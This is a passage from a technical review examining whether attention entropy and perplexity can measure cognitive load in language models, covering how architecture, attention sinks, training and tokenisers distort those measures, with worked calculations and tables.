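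A perplexity of 120 is strangely high for this model. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a perplexity of about 5 for the same Mistral model on books and mathematical writing. Correct answers to expert questions contain harder words than most prose, but also plenty of ordinary ones. The reference answers may have been so short that one unexpected name or number dominated the average. A few extreme questions could also have raised the figure, depending on how Shang and colleagues combined the results, which they don't explain. If nine questions have a perplexity of 10 and a tenth has 1,115, the mean perplexity is 120.5, but averaging the surprisals before taking the exponential gives 16.

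The fall could also have causes other than load. An instruction changes what kind of text the model predicts next. If the reference answers contain explanations, "Think step by step" makes that format more likely and lowers perplexity, even if the question is no easier to process. The "expert knowledge" label raises another problem, since a model may predict an answer badly only because it never learned the fact. Shang and colleagues list separating "hard to process" from "unknown" among the remaining problems.

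They also apply Cognitive Load Theory very flexibly, explaining a fall as helpful guidance, a rise as extraneous load and a nearly flat line as redundancy. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, relays a long-standing criticism that the theory can become impossible to refute if researchers apply it after seeing the results. Meeting that criticism here would require predicting the level at which the curve should turn before seeing the results.

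### Perplexity when models share their answers

Shang and colleagues then built CoThinker, a system where several copies of a model work on a problem over several rounds. Each copy gets its own thinking style, a few of the other copies' answers, and a shared summary of the group's work. The system follows fixed rules and doesn't use attention entropy or perplexity, so we can't use its benchmark scores to judge whether either measure works.

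They did use perplexity later, to examine how parts of the system help weaker models process the answers of stronger ones. This analysis covered a second model, Qwen3-8B, so it is the only part of their work on the two measures where models can be compared.

| Context given to the model | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.63 | 6.56 |
| Thinking styles added | 5.04 | 3.58 |
| One peer answer | 4.15 | 3.32 |
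| Three peer answers | 2.86 | 3.10 |
| Six peer answers | 2.09 | 1.86 |
| Shared summary added | 1.58 | 1.69 |

Both models put the six conditions in the same order, although the values differ. Perplexity therefore transfers here in the sense of ordering.

Shang and colleagues interpret the lower values as relief from load, but repetition is a simpler explanation. A summary of the group's solution, or several answers to the same question, will contain many of the words and numbers in the answer being scored, and a language model is much better at predicting text that has already appeared. Their comparison of different peers fits this explanation. Perplexity was 1.89 for Mistral and 1.54 for Qwen with three similar peer answers, compared with 3.10 and 2.79 with three dissimilar ones.

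Perplexity also failed to show when the system had too much to read. It kept falling as the number of peer answers rose to six. In a separate test with Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with two or three peer answers, and they attributed the decline beyond that to overload. If six answers overload a model, a measure of load should rise, but the tests used different models, so the contradiction isn't conclusive.

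### Higher entropy on the same task

Zhang and colleagues show much more clearly that attention entropy is related to performance, but their experiments keep the task the same. They studied parallel context encoding, a way to save computation on long prompts. Software splits the prompt into *P* pieces, and the model processes each piece without attending to the others. Only the final part of the prompt, such as the question, can attend to all of them. This cuts the number of token comparisons within the context to roughly 1/*P* of the usual number, but models trained with ordinary attention have never encountered this arrangement.

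The results for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of about 8,000 tokens show how badly this can go. The last three columns give percentages correct.

| Pieces | Perplexity on text | Learning from examples | Questions about retrieved documents | Finding planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 5.35 | 66.00 | 60.25 | 99.50 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.40 | 48.75 | 41.00 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.80 | 33.00 | 0.00 |

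Attention entropy at the final part of the prompt rose as performance got worse. In text prediction, where performance means perplexity, the correlation was about 0.95, so the two measures rose together while the text and its length stayed the same. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern.

The cause is the size of the keys that a head compares with its query. When the model processes pieces separately, these keys are smaller than usual, especially at the start of each piece, where the first token acts as an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever it contains. Smaller keys produce smaller scores for the softmax, and this flattens the weights. Suppose a head scores one of four tokens 4.57 higher than the others, giving it a weight of 0.97. Halving all the scores lowers that weight to about 0.77 and raises the entropy from 0.17 to 0.80, although the head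 still ranks the tokens in the same order.

Because a correlation doesn't establish a cause, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of lowering entropy. The first put the same short prefix before every piece, which removed the extra sinks. The prefix's wording hardly mattered, and even line breaks worked. The second kept only the pieces that received the most attention. Both methods lowered entropy and improved performance. With 64 pieces, keeping the top two raised the score for finding planted facts from 0 to about 25%.

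These experiments make it more plausible that entropy contributes to the problem, but they don't isolate its effect, because the prefix also repairs the abnormal hidden states and discarding pieces also removes irrelevant text. Selection sometimes brought entropy below its level under ordinary attention, yet neither method fully closed the performance gap. More concentrated attention wasn't always better. When the model had to learn from examples, keeping only one of the 64 pieces gave 26% accuracy, while keeping five gave 36%.

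Another test replaced the abnormal keys with those from ordinary processing but didn't change the values, which are the information that heads read from each token. This didn't consistently do better than the two remedies outside plain text prediction. The values evidently matter too, and attention entropy doesn't include them.

The change was in how the model processed the prompts, and the model did less arithmetic than before. Someone who had only the entropy and perplexity figures could have concluded instead that the prompts had become harder. High entropy can therefore be a sign of a malfunction. Zhang and colleagues associate high entropy with a broad understanding of the context when they define it, but with "uncertainty and confusion" when they explain the failures.

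### Other load scores

Researchers who take Cognitive Load Theory as a starting point have also disagreed about which load attention reflects. In *Cognitive Load Traces as Symbolic and Visual Accounts of Deep Model Cognition* (2025), Liu and Yu make attention entropy part of intrinsic load. Their formula for the intrinsic load at step *t* is

$$\text{IL}_t = \alpha_1 \widehat{H}_t + \alpha_2 \widehat{\text{Disp}}_t$$

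Here $\widehat{H}_t$ is attention entropy averaged over layers, $\widehat{\text{Disp}}_t$ measures how far the hidden states in different layers lie from their average, and the two coefficients weight these terms. Liu and Yu add scores for extraneous and germane load and track all three scores through the text, but at each step the entropy term still has the same problem with length.

Yilun Zhang instead uses attention to estimate extraneous load, counting retrieved text as waste if it gets little attention from the key terms of a question. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weights. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, Shang and colleagues would take the low entropy as a sign of light load, while Zhang would count the other three tokens as extraneous load.

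Adapala measured accuracy rather than internal signals, adding irrelevant text to questions that require several steps of reasoning. Gemini-2.0-Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly without distractions, and its accuracy fell as the irrelevant text increased. This shows directly that extra material harms performance, but the method doesn't work for weaker models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got every question wrong even without distractions, so their accuracy couldn't fall. An internal measure would be useful here because it could in principle still distinguish a slightly overloaded model from a severely overloaded one.

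### Limits that Shang and colleagues acknowledge

In a 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Shang and colleagues describe the two measures as diagnostic tools for testing ideas and designing systems. They advise against using them to detect overload while a model is running. Perplexity, as they use it, requires a correct answer, because an overloaded model can write fluently and still be wrong. Attention entropy doesn't require one, so it might be possible to detect overload with it during use, but they didn't test this in the pilot.

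Shang and colleagues also want measures that work across families of models, because their current ones "can be influenced by model architecture and tokenization". They don't estimate how large either influence is. They credit their reviewers with suggesting two alternatives, neither of which they tried. One is gradient-based sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly a model's output would respond to small changes in its input. The other is direct elicitation, which in its simplest form means asking the model how hard it finds a task.

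## How does a model's architecture change its attention entropy?

Shang and colleagues acknowledged that a model's architecture can influence attention entropy, and the influence is large. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models that differ in a single step of the attention calculation. The two predict held-out text almost equally well, with losses of 1.52 and 1.53, and score within about half a point of each other on five standard benchmarks. But on prompts of 8,000 tokens, their attention entropies are 6.02 and 10.71. If entropy measured effort, the second model would be working much harder.

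### Longer contexts raise the maximum

A head that can attend to *N* tokens has a maximum entropy of log *N*. Using natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, the maximum is 8.3 for 4,096 tokens and 10.4 for 32,768. The maximum also depends on which positions a researcher measures. The token at position *i* can attend to only *i* tokens, so the average over every position in a text of 4,096 tokens can't exceed about 7.3, while the entropy at the last token can reach 8.3. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* needs two different maxima because some of its attention distributions cover the whole prompt and others cover only the part with the test item.

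The higher maximum wouldn't matter if heads concentrated equally sharply at every length, but softmax makes that hard. Suppose all of a head's scores lie within a range of width *R*. The largest exponential is then at most $e^R$ times the smallest, and the softmax denominator is at least *N* times the smallest, so no token can get a weight above $e^R/N$. It follows that

$$H \ge \ln N - R$$

If attention scores span a range of 5, entropy is at least 3.3 for 4,096 tokens and at least 5.4 for 32,768, whatever the text contains. *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation* (2026) proves a similar result for rotary position embedding (RoPE), the usual way to give a language model information about word order. RoPE rotates query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. Rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, so the scores stay within fixed bounds and entropy grows without limit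 as the text gets longer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured this growth in models with 345 million parameters, trained on contexts of 8K (8,192) tokens. They compared full attention with three sparse designs, which select blocks of the text and attend mainly to those. All four models use HoPE, a variant of the RoPE position encoding. The middle columns of the table show the average absolute change in entropy, in nats, for the same tokens when the context grows beyond 8K. The last column shows how often each model retrieved a single planted fact.

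| Attention | Change at 16K | Change at 32K | Change at 64K | Facts retrieved at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.71 | 1.66 | 2.64 | 75% |
| DashAttention | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.38 | 13% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 25% |
| HiLS | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 100% |

As the context grows from 8K to 64K, the maximum entropy rises by ln 8, or 2.08. Full attention's entropy rose by more than that, so its heads must have become more diffuse even relative to the maximum. Native Sparse Attention and HiLS select a fixed number of blocks, so their entropy hardly changed. But stable entropy didn't ensure good retrieval. At 32K, Native Sparse Attention found only a quarter of the facts, while full attention found three quarters even though its entropy changed the most.

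Position encoding also matters. When Hu and colleagues put ordinary RoPE in HiLS instead of HoPE, the change in attention entropy at 16K rose from 0.10 to 2.37 and the model stopped retrieving anything at that length. Beyond the training length, some of RoPE's rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) had already found that models often missed planted facts where attention entropy was high.

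### Attention sinks lower the entropy

Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight across tokens even when none of them are useful. In most trained transformers, much of that weight goes to an attention sink at the first token.

Suppose a head gives a share *s* of its weight to the sink and divides the rest evenly among the other *N* − 1 tokens. Each of those tokens gets (1 − *s*)/(*N* − 1). Substituting these weights into the entropy formula gives

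$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{N-1} = h(s) + (1-s)\ln(N-1)$$

where $h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of a two-way split. It never exceeds 0.69, so the second term dominates in a long text. With 1,000 tokens, a sink share of 0.3 gives an entropy of 5.4 nats and a share of 0.9 gives 1.0. The effective number of tokens falls from about 232 to fewer than 3, although the head divides its remaining weight evenly in both cases.

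If the other weights are uneven, their entropy, $H_{\text{rest}}$, replaces ln(*N* − 1). *Contribution Weights* reports LLaMA-8B's average attention entropy with and without the first token. Under this version of the formula, a single head with those two values would have a sink share of about 75%.

Large attention sinks are common. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. Rizwan and colleagues also trained models of about a million parameters and found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, so the same architecture can have a strong sink or almost none, depending on how it was trained.

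Researchers don't agree on where a sink ends. Rizwan and colleagues count only the first token, while *Page-EntroKV* (2026), a method for saving memory during long prompts, counts the first four. Yang and colleagues use the first 10 tokens.

### Query-key normalization changes how sharp attention can be

The score that a head gives a token depends on the lengths of the query *q* and the key *k*, and on the angle θ between them:

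$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, often 128. Shorter keys flattened attention in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. *Norm×Direction* (2025), a study of vision models, proves that lengthening the query lowers the entropy of softmax attention even if the query's direction stays the same.

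Query-key normalization, or QK norm, removes most of a model's freedom to sharpen attention by lengthening its queries and keys. It rescales both to a standard length before the model compares them, which makes training more stable. If that length is √*d*, the score becomes √*d* cos θ and can't exceed 11.3 when *d* is 128. Suppose one relevant token among 1,000 has a cosine of 0.5 and the others have a cosine of 0. The relevant token gets a score of 5.7 and 22% of the weight, and the entropy is 5.9 nats. Without QK norm, the model could double the query's length, which would raise that token's weight to 99% and lower the entropy to 0.15 nats. Models with QK norm can usually still sharpen attention through learned gains that multiply the normalized vectors. But the gains are the same for every token, so the model can't use them to sharpen attention for one query and not the next.

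This step differs between the two models at the start of the section. Yang and colleagues measured both models on long texts with a planted fact. The table adds each entropy as a share of the maximum, assuming the values are in bits.

| Length | Without QK norm | Share of maximum | With QK norm | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.02 | 0.46 | 10.71 | 0.83 |
| 32,000 | 6.95 | 0.46 | 12.46 | 0.83 |
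| 128,000 | 7.62 | 0.45 | 14.14 | 0.83 |

Yang and colleagues don't state the unit of their entropy values, but the values with QK norm are too high to be in nats. The maximum for 8,000 tokens is 9.0 nats, well below 10.71. In bits the maximum is 13.0, and all six values are below it. Attention weights that don't sum to 1 could also explain the high values, but bits are the simpler explanation.

If the values are in bits, dividing them by the maximum entropy removes nearly all the effect of length but keeps the difference between the models. Part of that difference comes from the attention sink. At 8,000 tokens, the model without QK norm gives 39% of its attention to the first 10 tokens, and the model with QK norm gives them much less. If these averages came from a single head, removing the sink would raise its entropy from 6.02 bits to at most 8.2, closing less than half of the gap to the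 10.71 bits of the model with QK norm. The rest of the gap would have to come from that model spreading its attention more evenly over the remaining text.

### More heads allow a larger averaging effect

As explained earlier, averaging the heads' attention weights before taking the entropy can give a higher value than averaging their entropies. The size of this effect depends on the number of heads. Imagine picking one of *K* heads at random and then picking a token according to that head's weights. The entropy of the head and token together is ln *K* plus the average entropy of the heads, and the entropy of the token alone can't be larger. So

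$$\text{average of entropies} \;\le\; \text{entropy of average} \;\le\; \text{average of entropies} + \ln K$$

Averaging the attention weights across heads before computing entropy can give a result higher than the average of the heads' separate entropies, by as much as 2.8 nats in a layer with 16 heads and 3.5 in a layer with 32. A model with more heads could therefore have a higher layer entropy even if its individual heads were just as concentrated. Averaging the weights over layers or texts as well can increase the difference further.

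### Twenty-six models with the same training data

We can't tell from comparing published models which feature changes entropy, because the models also differ in their data and tokenisers. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, avoided this problem by training OlmPool, 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that all use the same tokeniser and the same data in the same order. Each model was trained on 140 billion tokens and then on another 10 billion in contexts of 64K tokens. The models differ mainly in normalization, sharing of keys between heads, use of sliding windows, and context length during the first stage of training.

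The researchers measured each head's entropy on 100 long documents, at positions 1K, 4K, 16K and 32K. They also measured how much attention went to the first 100 tokens, which they counted as the sink. On both measures, models with QK norm clustered separately from models without it. This is the best evidence that an ordinary design choice shifts attention entropy, because the text, tokeniser and training data stayed the same.

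The direction of the shift is less clear. Bertsch and colleagues claim in the heading above these results that QK norm reduces both entropy and sinks. Directly below it, they cite Yang and colleagues' finding that QK norm raises entropy, but don't comment on the contradiction. They plot the entropies but don't list the values in the main text or the appendices.

The two groups may have measured different quantities. Bertsch and colleagues took the entropy of each head separately. Yang and colleagues report the entropy of an "aggregated attention distribution", which suggests that they averaged the weights first. If so, both findings could be right. Suppose one model has ten heads that each give 40% of their weight to the same sink and spread the rest evenly over the same 1,000 tokens. A second model has ten heads without a sink, and each spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens that no other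 head attends to. The first model's entropy is higher than the second's when each head is measured separately, but lower when the weights are averaged first.

| | Sink share | Average of the heads' entropies | Entropy of the averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sink | 40% | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| Separate groups of tokens | 0% | 4.61 | 6.91 |

If the second model is the one with QK norm, the normalization lowers the entropy of individual heads, raises the entropy of their average and weakens the attention sink. Yang and colleagues also found that their model with QK norm put more attention on recent tokens, which could make individual heads more concentrated.

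Other differences could contribute. Yang and colleagues trained for 750 billion tokens and used texts with planted facts, while Bertsch and colleagues trained for much less and used ordinary documents. The heading could also be wrong. The averaging order is the most likely explanation because it would allow both results to be correct, but confirming it would require averaging in both orders on the same models.

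The two studies do agree that QK norm weakens sinks and harms performance on long texts. In OlmPool, stronger sinks correlated with better long-context scores, and the sink share accounted for 38% of the variation in those scores. A sink lowers entropy without necessarily harming the model, so low entropy could accompany good performance for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the text.

### Sliding windows, shared keys and gates

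In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent part of the text. The OlmPool models with sliding windows use three such layers, each covering 4,096 tokens, for every layer of full attention. At position 32K, the maximum entropy is 8.3 nats in the windowed layers and 10.4 in the full-attention layers. The average across layers is therefore at most 8.8, compared with 10.4 for a model with full attention throughout. The windowed layers also can't attend to the first token once it is outside the window. Bertsch and colleagues found weaker attention sinks even in the full-attention layers of these models.

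Layers within one model can specialize, too. Yang and colleagues built a model that alternates layers with RoPE and layers without position encoding. With 32,000 tokens, the layers without position encoding gave 33% of their attention to the first 10 tokens, while the RoPE layers gave them 0.5% and attended more to the end of the text. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compared the two kinds of head on books and found higher entropy in the heads without position encoding. The division between the two kinds shifted with the proportion of each. A model's average entropy therefore depends partly on how many layers or heads of each kind it has.

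Many models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. A typical model has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys. Each query head still has its own attention weights, so the entropy formula and its maximum stay the same. However, heads in a group use the same keys, which limits how differently they can attend. In OlmPool, models with more sharing generally had worse long-context scores, but Bertsch and colleagues don't report a separate effect on entropy.

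Gated attention can weaken the attention sink. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token, so a head with nothing to contribute can output almost nothing without putting its weight on a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues' gate reduced first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. If a head spread the rest of its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, the reduction would raise its entropy from 4.4 to 6.8 nats. A head whose gate is nearly closed would also have little effect on the output, whatever its entropy. With a single gate score shared by all heads, first-token attention was still 30.1%, and gating didn't have the published effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own tiny models.

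*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) relaxes the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, and reports higher entropy than ordinary attention in most layers, especially deep ones. The comparison needs care because entropy is defined for weights that sum to 1. If weights with an entropy of 5 nats are all halved, the usual formula gives 2.85, although the attention is just as spread out. Researchers can avoid this by first rescaling the weights to sum to 1, but that discards their original total, which the new design was meant to change.

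### Layers without softmax weights

Some newer models have few ordinary attention layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, use linear attention. Such a layer doesn't compare the current token with every earlier one. It keeps a summary of fixed size, called a state, and updates it at each token. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the update is

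$$S_t = \operatorname{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The vector $a_t$ controls how quickly each part of the state fades, and the last term adds the current token's key and value. The layer then multiplies the state by a query to get its output. Ignoring the output gate, the output at token *t* is a sum over earlier tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = q_t^{\top}\left(\prod_{i=j+1}^{t}\operatorname{Diag}(a_i)\right)k_j$$

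The $w_{t,j}$ act as attention weights, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so Shannon entropy isn't defined for them. State-space layers, another alternative to attention, also have a fixed-size state and have the same problem.

Rizwan and colleagues deal with this by calculating entropy only in the softmax layers. For Kimi K3, the result would cover only 24 of 93 layers and omit most of the layers that combine information from different tokens. It could also change simply because some computation had shifted from a softmax layer to a linear one.

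Another option is to use a form of linear attention whose weights are never negative and rescale them to sum to 1. *Norm×Direction* does this and proves that the resulting entropy, unlike that of softmax attention, doesn't depend on the length of the query vector. For example, suppose a query gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1. Linear attention divides the weight two to one, for an entropy of 0.64, and doubling the query's length doesn't change the split. With softmax, the same doubling lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37. Because a longer query concentrates only softmax attention, equal entropies in the two kinds of layer wouldn't mean the same thing.

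Sparse attention is easier to handle. Hu and colleagues calculated its entropy from an effective weight for every token in the text. HiLS, for instance, weights the selected blocks and then the tokens inside each one. If a block gets half of the total weight and a token gets 20% of the weight within that block, the token's effective weight is 10%. This makes the entropies of sparse and full attention comparable, at least arithmetically, but the entropy of sparse attention also depends on how the model selects blocks.

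Even ordinary attention weights can be hard to obtain, because fast software often computes a layer's output without storing them. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) recalculates them from the model's queries and keys, applying the same masks, scaling and any QK norm. Leaving out a QK norm that the model uses would give the entropy of different weights from the model's own.

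### Training also matters

Two models with the same architecture can differ because training starts from random values. OlmPool includes four pairs of models that differ only in these starting values. On HELMET, a test of long-context tasks, scores within a pair differed by up to 4.5 points with 32K tokens of context, compared with a range of 26.5 points across all 26 models. On average, changing the starting values shifted training loss and perplexity by less than 3% of their range across the models. Bertsch and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for attention entropy, so it's unclear how large a difference in entropy between two models must be to reflect more than chance.

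Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the entropy of individual attention heads across models in *Sparse Growing Transformer*. Two sizes of Qwen3 with the same numbers of layers and heads had very similar patterns, while Llama 3.2-1B had a different one. They conclude that attention entropy is a stable property of an architecture, but the comparison supports only the narrower claim that the pattern can stay the same across sizes within one model family. Qwen3 and Llama also differ in their training data, tokenisers and use of QK norm. The architecture also doesn't determine which head in a layer takes on which role, so a match between individual heads is probably partly due to how Qwen trained the models.

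Entropy also changes during training. When Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch, entropy generally fell over time, and the heads in deep layers began to differ from one another earlier than those in shallow layers. Two models with the same architecture could therefore differ in entropy because one had trained for longer.

### How well do the corrections work?

The most common correction is to divide entropy by its maximum, log *N*. This is essential when the maximum differs for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, for example, compares datasets with 4 and 35 blocks of features, whose maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6. The correction also works well on Yang and colleagues' figures, but only for the effect of length.

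Dividing by log *N* fully corrects for length only if entropy grows in proportion to the maximum, and in many heads it doesn't. A head that always divides its weight evenly among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 in any text. Its normalized entropy is 0.20 with 1,000 tokens and 0.12 with 100,000, so the correction creates an effect of length. The correction is too weak for Hu and colleagues' full-attention model, whose entropy changed by more than the maximum did. It also doesn't remove the effect of sinks. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, raising the sink share from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the normalized entropy from 0.79 to 0.15.

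Li and colleagues tried two other ways to limit the effect of length. One keeps only the *k* largest weights and rescales them, so the maximum entropy is log *k* for a text of any length. This discards small weights, which can make up most of the total when attention is spread out. The other keeps only the first 256 positions, but those include the sink. If a head gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 9,999 others, its entropy is 5.3 nats. Within the first 256 positions, the sink has 97.5% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.25 nats.

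Removing the sink makes models with and without strong sinks easier to compare, but it can make an inactive head look active. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 999 tokens, removing the sink raises its entropy from 1.0 to 6.9 nats. The head then appears to be reading the whole text, when it may be doing almost nothing. Removing the sink suits *Page-EntroKV*, which has to distinguish heads that attend mostly to a sink from heads that retrieve particular tokens, but it would be misleading in a measure of effort. Reporting the sink share $s$ and the entropy of the remaining weights $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately would avoid the problem. The original entropy can be recovered from them as $H = h(s) + (1-s)H_{\text{rest}}$, where $h$ is the binary entropy function.

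*QRAE* (2026), a method for shortening the documents that a search agent retrieves, can remove a sink without defining it first. It runs the model once with the user's question and once with a control input, and subtracts the second set of attention weights from the first. It keeps the positive differences, rescales them within each document, and divides their entropy by the log of the document's length. A token that gets equal attention in both runs drops out, which removes any sink that doesn't depend on the question. The result measures only the spread of the extra attention that the question causes, a narrower quantity than ordinary attention entropy, and it depends on the choice of control.

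It is safest to compare a head only with itself, on inputs of the same length and format, because the number of heads, the normalization and the type of layer then stay fixed. Even so, a head can behave very differently on different inputs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, found that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had an entropy below 0.00001, which requires more than 99.9999% of the weight to be on one position. The same head could be this rigid on one input and vary widely on another. They calculated these entropies from an approximation that groups tokens into segments, so the exact values may differ for individual tokens. Still, a researcher who selected a head because its entropy rose with difficulty on one set of prompts might see little change on another.

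Researchers who compare entropy only within heads also can't compare it directly between models, because a head in one model has no natural counterpart in another. They can still check whether inputs rank in the same order by entropy in both models, provided they choose the heads or the averaging rule before looking at the results. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* similarly compares how entropy changes from layer to layer instead of its absolute values.

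## How does the tokeniser change perplexity?

Suppose two models each give the same text a total surprisal of 200 nats. They predict it equally well, since both assign it a probability of $e^{-200}$. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 100 tokens, and the second's splits it into 130. The average surprisal is therefore 2.00 nats per token for the first model and 1.54 for the second, which gives perplexities of 7.4 and 4.7. The second model's perplexity is lower only because its tokeniser splits the text into more tokens.

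Splitting a text into more tokens lowers its perplexity if the total surprisal stays the same, because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and the later tokens often add very little. After "unic" in the unicorn passage, GPT-2 XL gives "orns" a probability close to 1, so the extra token adds almost nothing to the total surprisal but still counts in the average.

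### Converting between tokenisers

Let $L$ be the total surprisal in nats, $N$ the number of tokens and $B$ the number of bytes. Perplexity is $e^{L/N}$, and bits per byte (BPB) is $L/(B\ln 2)$. Eliminating $L$ gives

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 \text{PPL}, \qquad \text{PPL} = 2^{\,\text{BPB}\,\times\, B/N}$$

In the example, the first model needs 2.89 bits per token and has 100/450 tokens per byte. The second needs 2.22 bits per token and has 130/450 tokens per byte. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.64 bits per byte for both models. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this conversion to compare models that read single bytes with models that read tokens.

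Another option is to express one model's perplexity in the other model's tokens. Taylor and McCoy do this in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. If model A's tokeniser produces $n_A$ tokens and model B's produces $n_B$, the normalized perplexity of model B is

$$\text{PPL}_B^{\;n_B/n_A}$$

For the second model above, this is $4.66^{1.3}$, or 7.4, the same as for the first model. Taylor and McCoy applied the formula to 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference. The table shows three pairs of models whose order the formula reverses.

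| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

Mixtral 8x7B has the largest correction, 21.6%, although its tokeniser produces only 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. The correction raises perplexity to the power of the token ratio, so the percentage change grows with the perplexity. Mixtral 8x22B has the same token count but a lower perplexity, and its correction is 16.3%.

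The correction may not remove every effect of the tokeniser here. Five of the six token counts that Taylor and McCoy report are exact multiples of 512, which suggests the software split the text into windows of a fixed number of tokens. If so, a model with a finer tokeniser had less text in each window to base its predictions on.

These token counts also affect Shang and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had nearly equal baseline perplexities of 6.63 and 6.56. On WikiText-2, the Mixtral tokeniser, which is very similar to Mistral's, produces about 10% more tokens than Qwen's. If the same ratio held for the answers that Shang and colleagues scored, Mistral's baseline perplexity would be about 8.0 when calculated per Qwen token. This conversion would not change the order of the six conditions within each model, because the scored answers are the same in every condition.

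### Numbers, code and other languages

The tokeniser affects perplexity more for numbers than for English prose. Some tokenisers split numbers into single digits, and others use groups of up to three. No model can predict a random six-digit number better than chance, so its total surprisal is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, with either tokeniser. A model that predicts the number one digit at a time has a perplexity of 10, while a model that predicts it as two groups of three digits has a perplexity of 1,000. Both use 3.32 bits per byte. Perplexities on arithmetic problems are therefore especially hard to compare between models.

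Indentation in code causes a similar problem. Older tokenisers such as GPT-2's mostly use one token for each space at the start of a line, while many newer ones merge a run of spaces into one token. The spaces are usually easy to predict, so a tokeniser that keeps them separate adds many tokens with low surprisal and lowers the file's perplexity.

The differences between languages can be even larger. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenisers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The table shows how many tokens per character each tokeniser uses, relative to its figure for English.

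| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 8.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

GPT-2's tokeniser has few entries for Hindi and Japanese scripts, so it often falls back on single bytes, and a Japanese character takes three bytes. After adjusting for how many tokens each model uses for English, GPT-2 needs about four times as many tokens as Gemma 2 for the same Hindi text. Two models with these tokenisers could therefore give a Hindi text the same total probability but have different perplexities, such as 20 with Gemma 2's tokeniser and about 2 with GPT-2's.

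Chiu's figures are best treated as rough. Chiu reports that GPT-2 produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, but this figure depends on using spaces to count words, and Japanese rarely uses spaces. The ratio of 14.9 reported for Russian is too high to be right. A Russian letter takes two bytes and so at most two tokens, while an English token averages about five characters, which limits the ratio to roughly 10.

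Bits per byte doesn't make languages comparable either, because scripts use different numbers of bytes per character. Suppose an English sentence takes 100 bytes, its Hindi translation takes 250, and a model encodes each in 80 bits. The English sentence scores 0.80 bits per byte and the Hindi one 0.32, although the model assigned both the same probability. For comparisons between languages, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports both bits per byte and bits per sentence on translations of the same text, and describes bits per sentence as arguably fairer because the content stays the same.

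### One text, many token sequences

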